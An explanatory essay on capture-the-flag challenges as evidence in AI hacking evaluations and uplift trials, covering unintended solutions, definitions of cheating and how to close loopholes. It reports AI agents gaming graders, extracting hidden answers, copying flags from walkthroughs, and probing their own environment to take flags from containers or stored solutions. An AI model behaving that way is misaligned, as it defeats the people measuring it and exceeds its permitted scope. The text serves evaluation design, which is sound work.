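# Unintended solutions in hacking experiments: what a captured flag does and does not show

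## What a captured flag records

Capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges are practice hacking tasks. Each one gives participants a deliberately vulnerable target, such as a website, a program or an encrypted message, in which the designer has hidden a short secret string called the flag. Participants score points by finding the flag and submitting it. Hackers have competed in these challenges since the 1990s, and universities and employers use them for teaching and recruitment. More recently, researchers have used them to measure how well AI systems can hack and how much those systems help people hack. An unintended solution is a correct flag obtained in a way the designer did not plan. A trial that only counts flags includes these solutions, so its total may misrepresent what the participants did.

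### How a server scores a flag

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) collects 40 challenges from professional-level competitions to test AI agents, meaning AI models that can run commands and act on the results. One challenge is a website whose login requires a username, a password and a one-time password. The challenge's files reveal the username and password, and a bug in the site's code lets a visitor get past the one-time password. Anyone who finds both can log in and read the flag, a short phrase in curly brackets. The scoring program awards 1 for that exact phrase and 0 for anything else.

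In competitions between people, a scoring server checks the flags. CTFd is a popular open-source one, and its *Flag Type Plugins* includes the code for this check. The code confirms that the submitted string and the stored flag have the same length, compares them character by character, and returns "Correct" or "Incorrect". An organiser can loosen the match, for instance by ignoring capitalisation or accepting any string that fits a pattern. rCTF, another scoring server, makes the same kind of comparison by default, according to its *Flag providers*. A scoring server also records who has solved what for the leaderboard, but it does not take into account how a participant got the string.

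CTFd's documentation describes a flag as "the proof that a participant has successfully completed a challenge". Elsewhere CTFd calls it "sort of the proof", which is more accurate.

Researchers like this outcome because it is easy to check, whereas judging real security work takes expertise and time. *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), by the security-testing firm Include Security, gives the example of a page that seems to leak private data but is public on purpose. The tester has to reproduce the apparent leak and know enough about the client's business to tell whether it is a problem. A grader checking a flag only compares the submitted string with the correct one, so two graders cannot disagree. The comparison is instant, takes almost no effort to repeat for every participant, and is the same whoever submitted the string, so a grader's hopes for the AI cannot affect the score.

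### The uplift trial

An uplift trial is an experiment that estimates how much AI adds by comparing people with and without access to it on the same tasks. In the simplest version, researchers randomly assign people to one of two arms. Only people in the AI arm may use an AI system, though those in the control arm often keep ordinary internet search. Everyone gets the same amount of time. Because assignment is random, the two arms should be similar in skill and motivation, so a gap between their results is evidence of what AI access did.

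Suppose each arm has 60 people, and 30 in the AI arm capture a certain flag against 21 in the control arm. The estimated uplift is the difference between the two solve rates:

30/60 − 21/60 = 50% − 35% = 15 percentage points.

Real trials are more complicated, but the core is the same. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe a trial they ran at the research organisation RAND for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The 157 participants worked on network operations, operating-system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, half with AI tools and half without. On the easiest of three complete attack chains, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with a technical background. Most of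 the estimates for completing whole chains were not statistically significant.

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run randomised studies of AI access, and sorts their difficulties by the kind of validity at stake. Internal validity is about whether AI access caused the difference. External validity is about whether the result carries over to other people and settings. Construct validity is about whether the study measured what the researchers meant to measure, and a flag may not measure that. If nobody in the control arm uses a chatbot, randomisation supports the claim that AI access led to more correct strings, but it doesn't show that participants got those strings by carrying out an attack.

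### One web shop, several ways to the flag

In a hypothetical challenge, the designer builds a practice web shop and plants a database-injection flaw in its login form. The form passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database, so a visitor can write text that the database runs as a command instead of treating as a name or password. A participant who exploits this flaw can log in as the administrator, whose record contains the flag.

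A solution path is the sequence of actions someone takes to get a flag. The intended path is the one the designer planned and meant to test. Here, it runs from the login form, through the injection, to the administrator's record.

Suppose several participants submit this flag, but only one followed the intended path. Another ignored the login form and used an ordinary customer account to open the administrator's record, which worked because the shop's account page fails to check who is requesting a record. This attack exploits a real weakness that the designer had not noticed. Such alternatives are common enough that designers document them. OWASP Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure web shop used for security training, has an injection challenge to log in as the administrator, but the hints in its *Injection* chapter mention attacking a stolen copy of the administrator's scrambled password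 instead. For some other challenges in the chapter, only the planned method solves the challenge, even where another would produce the same result.

One participant got the flag with less work by opening a backup of the database that the designer had left in a public folder. This kind of mistake is easy to make, because designers often give participants a copy of the target's files to study and can forget to replace the real flag in it. Zhang and colleagues put a dummy flag in the copy for their one-time-password challenge and kept the real one on the server.

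One participant guessed the flag. The designer had made it a joke about the flaw, in the competition's usual format, and the participant had seen many such jokes.

A participant can also submit a flag copied from someone else. If every copy of the shop holds the same flag, a friend who has solved the challenge can pass it on, and it will work. Juice Shop copies share flags by design when used in a competition. OWASP Juice Shop's *Hosting a CTF event* tells organisers to give every participant's copy the same secret key, because the central server has to recognise the codes that the copies produce. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Using Capture the Flag Games in University Courses* (2020), Vykopal, Švábenský and Chang found signs that some of their students had shared flags. Pairs of students submitted the same flag at almost the same moment, and some students solved challenges without downloading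 the file they were supposed to analyse.

The answer can also come from a stranger on the internet. Participants in public competitions often post full solutions afterwards, and the Juice Shop guide warns that so many are now available that using the shop for a contest with prize money may be unwise. An AI model may also have been trained on a published solution, so a participant who gets the flag from a chatbot may not know that the answer was copied.

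A judge who sees more than the flag itself may still be unable to tell how it was obtained. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026), a study of a competition in which participants used AI agents, describes submissions whose early steps looked reasonable but whose final script displayed a flag that someone had typed into it. The judges could not tell whether the flag came from the documented work or from a public write-up.

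The server records the same result, "correct", for all the participants in the web shop. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, raise the same problem with tests of AI agents working alone, where a model may run the planned exploit, read an exposed flag, recall or look up a solution, or guess. They write that the usual benchmarks "verify the answer, but not the execution that produced it".

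### From a matched string to a capability

Nobody runs an uplift trial to learn about strings. The interest is in what people could do to real systems, and getting there takes a chain of three claims:

1. The submitted string matched the stored one.
2. This person performed this attack.
3. This person could attack comparable real systems.

The server establishes the opening claim more or less beyond doubt. Each of the others needs evidence of its own.

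In an AI arm, "this person" in the second claim is best read as the person together with whatever tools the arm allows. If a chatbot writes the injection text and the participant pastes it into the login form, the attack took place, and the trial is designed to count that kind of help. The person's share of the work can become very small. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the challenges from the RAND trial, with prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The claim still requires that someone or something carried out the attack. The same researchers saw one model save time by building on what a different model had already done to the target, so a flag can also depend partly on an earlier attacker's work.

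People who study examinations have a well-developed method for handling such chains. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) applies it to medical training, where a student performs a procedure on a simulator and the school wants to know how the student will perform with future patients. The method comes from the measurement theorist Michael Kane, who separated four inferences. Scoring goes from what the student did to the recorded score, generalisation from that score to performance across the whole range of test tasks, extrapolation from the test to real life, and the last inference from there to a decision. In the web shop, the step from a matched string to a performed attack is part of scoring. Generalisation would extend to other injection flaws and practice targets, extrapolation would extend to real companies' websites, and the decision might be whether to release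 an AI model.

Good evidence at one step does not make up for a gap at another. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies Kane's approach to AI evaluation and quotes Kane's maxim that "a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link". Reynolds adds that two well-supported links may fail to form a chain, because the conclusion of one is not the starting point of the other. For example, a strong study might show that people who can carry out the web shop's injection can usually do the same to real shops. That study would support no conclusion about a participant who read the flag in a backup file, since that participant never carried out the injection.

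Unintended solutions can account for an entire uplift estimate. In the earlier example, if nine of the 30 solvers in the AI arm found the backup file and all 21 in the control arm used the injection, then 21 people in each arm performed the planned attack, and the whole 15-point difference comes from the backup file. The result would not show that AI helped more people perform the planned attack. It may still be worth knowing, since a real intruder would gladly use such a file, but the researchers have to decide before the trial whether to count that solution.

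The subject here is whether a matched string shows that a participant performed an attack. Whether performing it shows an ability to attack real systems is a separate and larger question, and there is considerable doubt about the answer. A trial could establish exactly how every participant got every flag without settling it. Zhang and colleagues think that carefully chosen challenges can stand in for real hacking, but note that a typical one tests a single skill in isolation. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues asked, about a cybersecurity study, who would care about the uplift if the tasks were not realistic. The usual worry is that nobody is defending the target. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) wrote that the institute moved beyond public CTF challenges to its own simulated networks partly because the challenges represented defensive monitoring poorly. AISI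 acknowledges in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that even these networks lack active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts.

Flags can also understate a participant's progress. Someone who finds the web shop's flaw and works out how to exploit it, but runs out of time one step short, scores zero, the same as someone who never opened the page. Zhang and colleagues split each challenge into subtasks with their own questions, such as which file contains the bug, so that an agent can earn partial credit. In the RAND trial, almost nobody finished the harder attack chains, with or without AI, so there were too few completed chains for a useful comparison. Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in the chains, and a single flag at the end would not have recorded those gains.

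## Deciding before the trial which solutions count

The participant who opened the web shop's administrator record through the unchecked account page broke into the shop, while the participant who guessed the flag did not break into anything. Both solutions are unintended, which means only that the designer did not plan them. Whether a solution is valid depends on what the researchers want to learn, so they can reasonably accept one of these flags and reject the other.

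An alternative exploit is a real attack on the target that uses a weakness other than the planned one, like the account page. A shortcut is a way to the flag that needs no real attack on the target, like the guess, the copied answer or the backup file. Challenge writers already make roughly this distinction. TU Graz's *SEAD KU Intro* (2023), a set of slides for students who have to build a challenge, advises them to avoid unintended shortcuts but says unintended exploits are "fine" if they are more complex than the planned one. That condition makes sense in a course, where the teacher wants students to work for the flag, but less sense in a trial, because an easy exploit is still a real attack on the target.

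### The case for counting every flag

A real intruder who wants a shop's customer data isn't limited to an intended path and will use whichever weakness they find first. Noticing that the account page is easier to attack than the login form is part of being good at hacking.

AI agents also solve tasks in unintended ways. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 898 tasks built on known vulnerabilities in real software, including the Linux kernel. The agents had to turn each vulnerability into a working attack that retrieved a flag, but they often got the flag through a different vulnerability. Usually an agent came across a more powerful one nearby while studying the one it had been given. More rarely, an agent concluded that the given vulnerability was unusable and looked for new ones, by reading the source code or, in a few instances, by feeding the program large numbers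 of test inputs. Wang and colleagues regard this as an important sign of capability in its own right. It would be odd for a study of whether AI can break into software to score such a run as a plain failure.

Competition organisers usually let unintended solutions stand. rCTF's *During the CTF* advises them not to edit a challenge that a team has already solved, even if another team later finds an unintended solution. They can instead release a repaired version as a separate "revenge" challenge. rCTF's *Common mistakes* adds that organisers should password-protect the repaired version's source code with the original flag, because the people who solved the original have earned the right to compare the two. Coldwind, a veteran CTF player, recalls that people once often treated even hacking the organisers' own infrastructure, including the scoreboard, as within the spirit of the competition.

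A competition can accept unintended solutions because it only has to rank teams fairly, and every team had the same chance to find them. A trial's score has to be meaningful outside the event, so an equal chance is not enough.

### The case against

If researchers report that AI access helped people exploit injection flaws, they should count only the people who exploited one. Many shortcuts also exist only because the target is a test. A real online shop, for example, has no guessable flag and no published walkthrough that gives the answer.

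*CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes a task in which an agent had to trick a vulnerable website into contacting a forbidden server. Some agents contacted the server themselves, over the network that connected the test machines, without attacking the website, and the grader accepted it. Zhu and colleagues use a standard they call task validity, under which a task counts as completed if and only if the agent shows the required capability.

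Excluding shortcuts of that kind is easy to defend, but excluding alternative exploits, as Wang and colleagues do in their main score, is harder. An agent succeeds only if it captures the flag and a judge, also an AI agent, confirms from the record of the run that it used the given flaw. They give two reasons for this rule. First, real software often contains several flaws, some easier to exploit than the target, and an agent may already know about weaknesses in old versions. Second, a fixed flaw gives every agent the same task and suits defenders who want to know how dangerous that flaw is.

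The choice of which solutions count has a large effect on the results. The raw flag count includes every correct flag, whatever the path, while the path-verified count includes only flags whose recorded path meets the written rule. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a raw count of 210 and a verified count of 120. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had 226 and 157, so its lead grew from 16 flags to 37. Among lower-scoring models, GLM-5.1 had a higher raw count than Claude Opus 4.7, 11 to 9, but a lower verified count, 4 to 7.

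### What the trial is asking

Which solutions should count depends on the question the trial is meant to answer. A government worried about novices breaking into small businesses would probably ask whether participants can compromise the system. Alternative exploits then count, because the shop is compromised whichever flaw the participant used. An AI developer deciding whether its model should help with injection attacks would ask whether participants can exploit that class of flaw, so an attack through another class would not count.

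The kind of help allowed also depends on the research question. The competition in *AI In Cybersecurity Education* had an autonomous setting, in which people could design an agent and its prompts beforehand and watch it run, but could not step in. Giving the agent technical details of the exploit broke that rule. In an uplift trial, by contrast, researchers want to observe a person steering an AI towards the exploit.

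Researchers need to decide which solutions count before they see any results, because the rule can greatly change the result, and choosing it afterwards would mean choosing the result. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. The model cheated often, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's standard method, which marks cheating as failure, gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a very wide margin of error because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data left. METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust.

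### Two official definitions of cheating

Government testers in the US and the UK have each published a definition of cheating by AI models. The definitions overlap a good deal but use different criteria.

Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, give the definition of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the standards agency NIST. A model cheats when it takes advantage of a mismatch between what the evaluators meant a task to measure and how they built it, and so undermines the measurement. They divide cheating into two types:

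- Solution contamination means that the model gets hold of information that improperly reveals the answer, such as a walkthrough containing the flag.
- Grader gaming means that the model satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task, such as crashing a server with junk traffic when the task was to exploit a particular flaw.

Whether a solution counts depends on what the evaluator intended. NIST's *Background* explains that a solution can be cheating even if the prompt did not forbid it, whether or not the model understood what the evaluator wanted. NIST also points out that loopholes make comparisons unfair, because they penalise models that stick to the intent of the instructions. A comparison between the arms of an uplift trial could be unfair in the same way if people in one arm were less willing to use loopholes than people in the other.

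In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AISI, each hacking task has a written scope and set of rules. AISI defines cheating as an action "out of scope for the task or explicitly disallowed by the rules" that aims at a shortcut, workaround or unintended solution. Attempts count as cheating, so a model can cheat without capturing a flag.

The definitions disagree about one of CAISI's own cases. Some models used internet access to find walkthroughs for Cybench challenges and submitted the flags they found there. CAISI acknowledges in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that its instructions had not told the models to avoid this. It still counted the act as cheating, because a copied flag is not evidence of hacking ability. Under AISI's definition, the same act would not be cheating unless the task's scope ruled out those websites. AISI does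 list searching for solutions among the cheating it sees, but its own tasks have a scope and rules that a model can break.

A solution can also break the letter of a rule but not its intent. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents exploit known flaws in web software, used to limit models to the information and files provided. CAISI thought it reasonable for a model to download the target's source code, as a human researcher would, even though this broke the rule.

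In a trial with human participants, the researchers' intent should decide whether a flag counts, because an unforeseen shortcut spoils the measurement whether or not anyone banned it. Written rules should decide whether a participant misbehaved, since people can't be blamed for breaking a rule nobody told them about. A participant who opens the backup file in good faith has not cheated in any ordinary sense, even if the flag does not count. Another may commit overreach, meaning an action against a system outside the authorised scope, and still capture the flag by the planned attack.

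The two approaches give different results less often when the instructions are good. CAISI recommends stating all the rules that evaluators intend to enforce and no others. It warns against strictness for its own sake, because banning legitimate methods hides what a model could do in a realistic setting.

These bodies also differ in their vocabulary. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) uses "unintended solution" to mean cheating that led directly to a solve. Here the term also covers alternative exploits that may be acceptable in a trial.

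### Sorting the routes

For most routes, it is enough to ask whether the route required a real attack on the target and whether it would exist outside the experiment. The second question is close to CAISI's test for contamination, which is whether the information would be available in the realistic setting that the evaluation imitates. CAISI once found that agents had discovered a flag left by accident in a task's configuration file. A real system has no such file, but a real shop might well leave a database backup in a public folder.

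The table applies both questions to the web shop and some harder cases, then gives a suggested verdict for each of the two trial questions.

| Route | Real attack on the target? | Would exist outside the experiment? | "Can they compromise this shop?" | "Can they exploit injection flaws?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection through the login form | Yes | Yes | Count | Count |
| Administrator's record through the account page | Yes | Yes | Count | Reject |
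| Database backup in a public folder | No | Yes | Count, but report separately | Reject |
| Guessed flag | No | No | Reject | Reject |
| Flag copied from a friend, a write-up or an AI's memory | No | No | Reject | Reject |
| Default password on the shop's administration page | Yes | Yes, if real shops ship with it | Count | Reject |
| Default password on the researchers' equipment | No | No | Reject | Reject |
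| Flooding the server, where a crash is the scored effect | Yes | Only if a real server would also go down | Count only if it would | Reject |
| Flag deduced from the shop's source code alone | No | Rarely | Reject | Reject |

Using the backup file counts as stealing the shop's data, which is what a real thief would want, but not as exploiting a weakness in the software. Whether the file is there depends on how carefully the designer tidied up, so researchers should be able to show the result with and without this solution.

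Using a default password looks like guessing. TU Graz tells its students not to make people guess usernames or passwords, because a challenge should offer a path to the goal. But if a product ships with a known password and its owner never changes it, logging in with that password is a real attack. It also matters whether the password protects the target or the experiment's own systems. *Oh My Rogue Agent*, a blog post by the security company ProjectDiscovery, describes a run in which a DeepSeek V4 Pro agent attacked the experiment instead of the target. After getting stuck on a challenge, the agent searched the machine it was working on, found a secret file, and used a default password to get into a local service. Through that service, it took the flag directly from the container running the challenge.

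Crashing a server by an unintended method is hard to classify because the server really does go down. Suppose the task is to take the shop offline with a single crafted request that sends it into an endless loop, and a participant floods it with random data instead. If the trial is about injection or another named flaw, the flood clearly shouldn't count, and such an attempt is a failure under CAISI's current rules. If the trial is about whether people can knock a site offline, there is an argument for counting it. But a small practice server may be much easier to flood than a commercial site with protection against heavy traffic, so the researchers would need some reason to think the flood would work elsewhere.

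Whether a flag deduced from source code should count depends on the target. If the web shop's code computes the flag from a formula, someone can work it out without touching the shop, and that should not count as a compromise. In a reverse-engineering challenge, where the task is to study a program and find what it hides, the same deduction may be the skill being tested. Milner and colleagues found that 10.9% of the flags in their AI agents' runs came from reasoning with no observable attack, and human reviewers had checked that reasoning. All six models deduced the flag this way on one challenge, and all six got it on another because the challenge exposed it. Milner and colleagues concede that on trivial challenges even a human reviewer cannot always tell an exploit from a shortcut, so a protocol needs a default for unclear cases.

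Outside the experiment, attackers can use published exploit code. CAISI forbids models on CVE-Bench to look up such code, and the judge in ExploitGym is meant to reject runs that reproduce a known public exploit. Both restrictions make sense for measuring skill at writing exploits, but they would be a mistake in a trial of what a novice could do to an unpatched website, because that novice could often download the code. Researchers therefore have to specify in the protocol what kind of attacker the participants represent.

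It is uncertain how often these decisions will come up. ProjectDiscovery states that roughly 20% of AI solutions to its internal CTF challenges used a different vulnerability from the planned one. The company is building an AI security product, and its post does not give the number of challenges or runs behind the figure. Several of the post's examples are not alternative exploits. In one, a small model found the service where the company stored records of its test runs, read the solutions to other challenges there and submitted a flag it had found. If the 20% includes cases like that, the share of true alternative exploits is lower. In ExploitGym the share was higher, with 43% of GPT-5.5's flags and 31% of Mythos Preview's failing the check that the given flaw was used, but those targets were large real programs with more flaws to find. Neither figure describes people, with or without AI.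 Still, both are high enough to justify writing a rule for alternative exploits.

### A sample rule

CAISI's revised instructions for CVE-Bench are a good example because they are specific. Models may download and inspect the target's source code but may not look up analyses of the flaw or code that exploits it. If a model causes the required effect without using the given flaw, the task ends and the attempt counts as a failure.

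The rule below adapts that approach to the web-shop trial, assuming the main question is about injection flaws and compromise of the shop is a secondary one. A trace is a record, in order, of a participant's actions and their results.

1. The main result is the number of participants in each arm who obtain the flag by exploiting a database-injection flaw anywhere in the shop.
2. The secondary result is the number who obtain the flag by any real attack on the shop, or from data that a real shop could plausibly expose. Researchers will report exposed data separately.
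3. A flag counts towards neither result if the participant guessed it, deduced it without attacking the shop, or received it from another person. The same applies to a flag from a published solution, from an AI model's memory of one, or from a file that exists only because the shop is a test.
4. All participants may read general documentation, inspect any source code supplied and use standard hacking tools. They may not search for solutions to this challenge. Participants in the AI arm may also have the AI plan, write or carry out any part of the attack.
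5. Participants may attack only the shop at the address they receive. Researchers will record any action against another system, and a flag obtained through such an action does not count.
6. Participants who submit the flag may keep working until their time is up. A later attack that satisfies the rule for the main result counts, even though the flag is the same.
7. Two reviewers who do not know the participant's arm will classify each solution from its trace. If they cannot establish how the participant got the flag, it counts towards neither result, and researchers will report how many such flags there were.
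8. If a route comes up that these rules do not cover, the reviewers will decide on it before anyone compares the arms, and will apply the decision to both.

The main result includes solutions that use injection flaws the designer did not plan, such as one in the shop's search box. These are alternative exploits, but they use the skill the trial is meant to measure. Wang and colleagues' rule is narrower because they wanted to compare agents on one particular flaw.

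Letting participants continue departs from CAISI's practice of ending the task. Someone who takes the backup file may also be able to perform the injection, and stopping them there would record them as lacking a skill that had not been tested. Telling participants in advance that only injection counts would help, but it would also reveal the flaw, and finding the flaw may be a large part of the task. CAISI did not have this problem because its models were told from the start which flaw to exploit. In the web-shop trial, the researchers could give participants the rules about permitted tools, outside solutions and scope, but keep the definition of the main result in the research protocol. They could then invite everyone who submits the flag, in both arms, to spend the remaining time looking for another way in.

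## Finding and closing shortcuts in the challenges

Deleting the database backup from the web shop's public folder takes a minute. If nobody notices the file until participants have opened it, the researchers have to work out from traces who used it, and they may never learn whether those people could have performed the injection. Looking for shortcuts before the trial takes much less work. It involves six steps: writing a reference solution, testing a patched copy of the target, searching for leftover copies of the flag, checking the network, asking outsiders to attempt the challenge, and having AI agents attempt it many times.

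### A reference solution

A reference solution is a script that follows the intended path and prints the flag. For the web shop, it would send the injection text to the login form, open the administrator's record and copy the flag. Researchers should run it from a participant's machine with a participant's permissions, since the designer's own computer may have access that participants lack. If the script fails there, the challenge may be impossible.

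Many published tests lack such scripts. In *From Runnable to Verifiable*, Chen (2026) audited the code behind research on AI systems that reproduce known vulnerabilities. CVE-Bench came with official solutions for only 1 of its 40 challenges, and when Chen ran an official solution, it finished without producing the effect the grader checks for. Wang and colleagues do not have a working exploit for every task in ExploitGym, because exploits for real software are so hard to write, and they accept that some of their tasks may be impossible. Researchers who build a few challenges for their own trial don't face that difficulty, so they should have a working script for each one.

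A script can also print the right flag for the wrong reason, for example by reading it from a file that participants never see, so someone other than the script's writer should read the script. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) describes a system that automates both checks. It runs each exploit with a checking script to confirm that the correct flag comes out, and allows up to five attempts to fix the checking script. A separate AI agent then reads the checking script for unsupported assumptions and unreliable methods.

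Researchers should run the reference solution again with harmless input. For example, an ordinary customer's name and password should not produce the administrator's flag. When Chen ran 19 scripts with harmless input, 7 still reported a successful attack. Two CVE-Bench tasks counted a failed login as a success until Zhu and colleagues corrected them.

### The patched-target test

Next, researchers make a second copy of the web shop and repair the login form so that the database treats whatever a visitor types as plain text. They change nothing else, and the flag stays in the administrator's record. The reference solution should now fail. Testers then try to get the flag from the repaired copy by any means. Since the planned path is closed, anyone who captures the flag must have used another path.

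| Attempt on the patched shop | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer logs in | Works | The repair has not broken the shop |
| Reference solution | No flag | The solution depends on the planned flaw, and the repair works |
| Reference solution | Flag | The repair is incomplete, or the solution never used the flaw |
| Administrator's record through the account page | Flag | There is an alternative exploit |
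| Database backup in the public folder | Flag | There is a shortcut |
| Injection through the search box | Flag | There is a second injection flaw, which the trial's rule may accept |

The customer login matters because a broken shop would also give up no flags, and the researchers might take that as good news.

Researchers don't have to close every unintended path they find. Under the sample rule for the web-shop trial, an attack through the account page counts towards the secondary result, so the researchers might leave that flaw in place and make sure they can tell from their traces who used it. The rule also allows the backup file, but a designer who left it there by accident will probably want to delete it. After each repair the testers should try again, because they can miss a harder path when an easy one is available. If they eventually find nothing, the researchers know only that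 these testers found nothing in the time they had.

*BountyBench* (2025) counts an exploit only if it works on the vulnerable version of the software and fails on a patched one. One task is to delete another user's project while logged in with the wrong account, which the patched version does not allow. *CyberBinGym* (2026) likewise requires an input that triggers the expected failure in the vulnerable program and leaves the patched one running. A grader can rerun an exploit on both versions but cannot do this with a flag, which is only a string, so *CyberBinGym* also checks the records of the runs by hand. It rejects flags that an agent took directly from the test environment or obtained through a feature of the target that already lets users run commands.

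The scripts in this part of Chen's audit came from a collection of 102 known vulnerabilities, and each is supposed to crash the target or print a message when its attack succeeds. Chen reached a verdict on 30 that had appeared to succeed, and 20 of them gave the same sign of success on the patched version. One was meant to reproduce a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, which an attacker triggers with a malformed message. The script, which contained the comment "simulate vulnerability", instead called one of the library's functions with an empty argument, which crashes the fixed version too.

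Two-thirds is probably too high an estimate of the share of such scripts that are faulty. The scripts behind that figure all came from one collection, and for some old systems the official update source no longer carried the fix, so the "patched" version may still have contained the flaw. The same mistake can happen in a trial, so someone should confirm that the patched shop contains the fix before blaming the reference solution.

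### Leftover flags and earlier visitors

Researchers should next search for leftover copies of the flag, like the one CAISI's agents found in a Cybench configuration file. CAISI also lists version histories and leftover solution files as sources of leaks. Version histories are easy to overlook, because a flag deleted from the current file remains in the older saved versions.

A long random flag makes it simpler to search for copies of the flag, since any match is a real copy, and it also makes guessing hopeless. The search should cover every file participants receive, everything they can read on their own machines, and everything they could read on the target without attacking it, including logs and backups. It should include common encodings of the flag as well as the flag itself. The usual fix is to delete the file or remove the flag from it, and CAISI recommends removing version histories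 altogether.

Traces of earlier runs can also reveal the answer. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics chips, did not clear correct answers from the chip's memory, where agents could read them. When researchers gave AI agents the RAND trial's challenges, one model built on another's changes to the target. In the web shop, one participant might likewise create a new administrator account that is still there for the next. Giving every participant a fresh copy of the shop prevents this.

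### What participants can reach

A flag that is protected on the target can still be exposed elsewhere on the network. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes ten challenges that the two security companies modelled on real break-ins. In one of them, after failing to break into the website, an agent began exploring the environment it was running in. A configuration mistake had left a network port open to a database of information about the running agents. The agent identified the type of port, connected, found the flag in the database and submitted it. The companies then fixed the environment's isolation.

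Researchers can look for shortcuts by scanning the network from a participant's machine and listing everything that responds. For the web shop, the list should contain only the shop and any tools the rules allow. They should repeat the scan from the shop's server, because a participant who breaks into it can launch further attacks from there.

Access to the wider internet is harder to settle because it has legitimate uses. CAISI reviewed its agents' records and found that they had installed software, read documentation and, in cryptography challenges, looked up the factors of large numbers. It decided to allow software installation and a list of approved sites in its hacking tests, and to run its coding tests offline. An uplift trial needs one more exception, because the AI arm has to reach its AI system. Internet access should otherwise be the same for both arms, or the trial will measure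 the effect of that difference along with the effect of AI.

### Outsiders first, then agents

The designer of a challenge is likely to miss its shortcuts, because someone who knows about the injection will go straight to the login form and may never open the public folder. Testers from outside the design team should receive the same instructions as participants, plus a request to find the easiest way to the flag. Some testers should be experienced, since they will find the most paths. Others should be about as skilled as the participants, because a challenge that an expert can solve may be too hard for them.

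At Wiz Research and Irregular, an experienced penetration tester (someone paid to break into systems to find their weaknesses) solved every challenge before the agents tried it. The comparison showed that people and agents miss different things. One challenge depended on an uploads folder left open to the internet. An experienced person finds such a folder quickly with standard tools, but the agents wrote their own lists of folder names and failed when the list didn't include "uploads". Another challenge required searching public code for exposed passwords, and no agent tried this. The agents used models from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better, but an open folder is the kind of mistake a challenge designer makes. In another challenge, an agent identified the website's software from the wording and time format of an error page, and went directly to a file containing the flag.

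Agents don't take the same path every time, so it helps that they are cheap enough to run many times. On three of the ten challenges, the agents found the flag in only 30% to 60% of runs. If an agent finds a particular path in a fraction *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Ten runs have about a 3% chance of missing a path that turns up in 30% of runs, and a 60% chance of missing one that turns up in 5%. Researchers need about 60 runs to bring that second chance below 5%. A trial with hundreds of participants may well include someone who finds the rarer path.

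Finding shortcuts requires checking how agents got their flags as well as counting them, and a surprising success rate is a good place to start. Zhu, Jin and colleagues suggest looking for agents that fail on easy tasks, which may mean the tasks are impossible, and for agents that succeed only on difficult ones, which may mean there is a shortcut. Zhu and colleagues found CVE-Bench's forbidden-server loophole this way, when an agent based on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model by then, kept succeeding on a complicated task that required building a malicious website.

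Most of the loopholes that CAISI found were also in an internal version of CVE-Bench that included some private tasks. According to Hamin and Edelman, models succeeded by crashing the server without using the planned flaw in 4.8% of all logs from this benchmark, and by finding the answer online in 0.3% of Cybench logs. Both figures are lower bounds, because the reviewers may have missed cases. They are also shares of all runs, including failures, so the share of successes that came from cheating was higher.

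Five models from two companies used such loopholes across the 15 tasks, and several succeeded on the same few tasks. When different models find the same loophole, the task is probably at fault, and repairing those few tasks would remove most of the problem. The overlap also suggests that a handful of different models can find many of the loopholes that later models would use, though a more capable model may still find new ones. People may take still other routes, so agents cannot replace the human testers.

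### What CVE-Bench changed

Zhu and colleagues released version 2.0 of CVE-Bench to close the loopholes they had found. The largest change was to the grading of time-based injection, a technique for getting information from a database that does not display its answers. An attacker instructs the database to pause if a guess is correct, then checks for a delay. The old grader searched the database's log for the command that causes a pause. An agent could pass by putting that command in a part of the query that never ran, for instance after a condition that was already false. The new grader requires the agent to extract data from a particular column. The change affected nine tasks, and success rates on them fell by as much as 32.5 percentage points.

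Another change made the forbidden server accept connections only from the website under attack. This affected three tasks, and success rates fell by up to 10%. In another task, attackers had been able to open the administrator's page without logging in.

Some less prominent repairs are closer to what a trial designer would have to do. Several CVE-Bench tasks used the same version of a program called LoLLMS, but each task targeted a different flaw in it, so an agent assigned one flaw could succeed by exploiting another. Zhu and colleagues restricted the program's settings separately for each task so that the other flaws no longer worked. The web shop's designer could likewise restrict the account page if the trial were only about injection.

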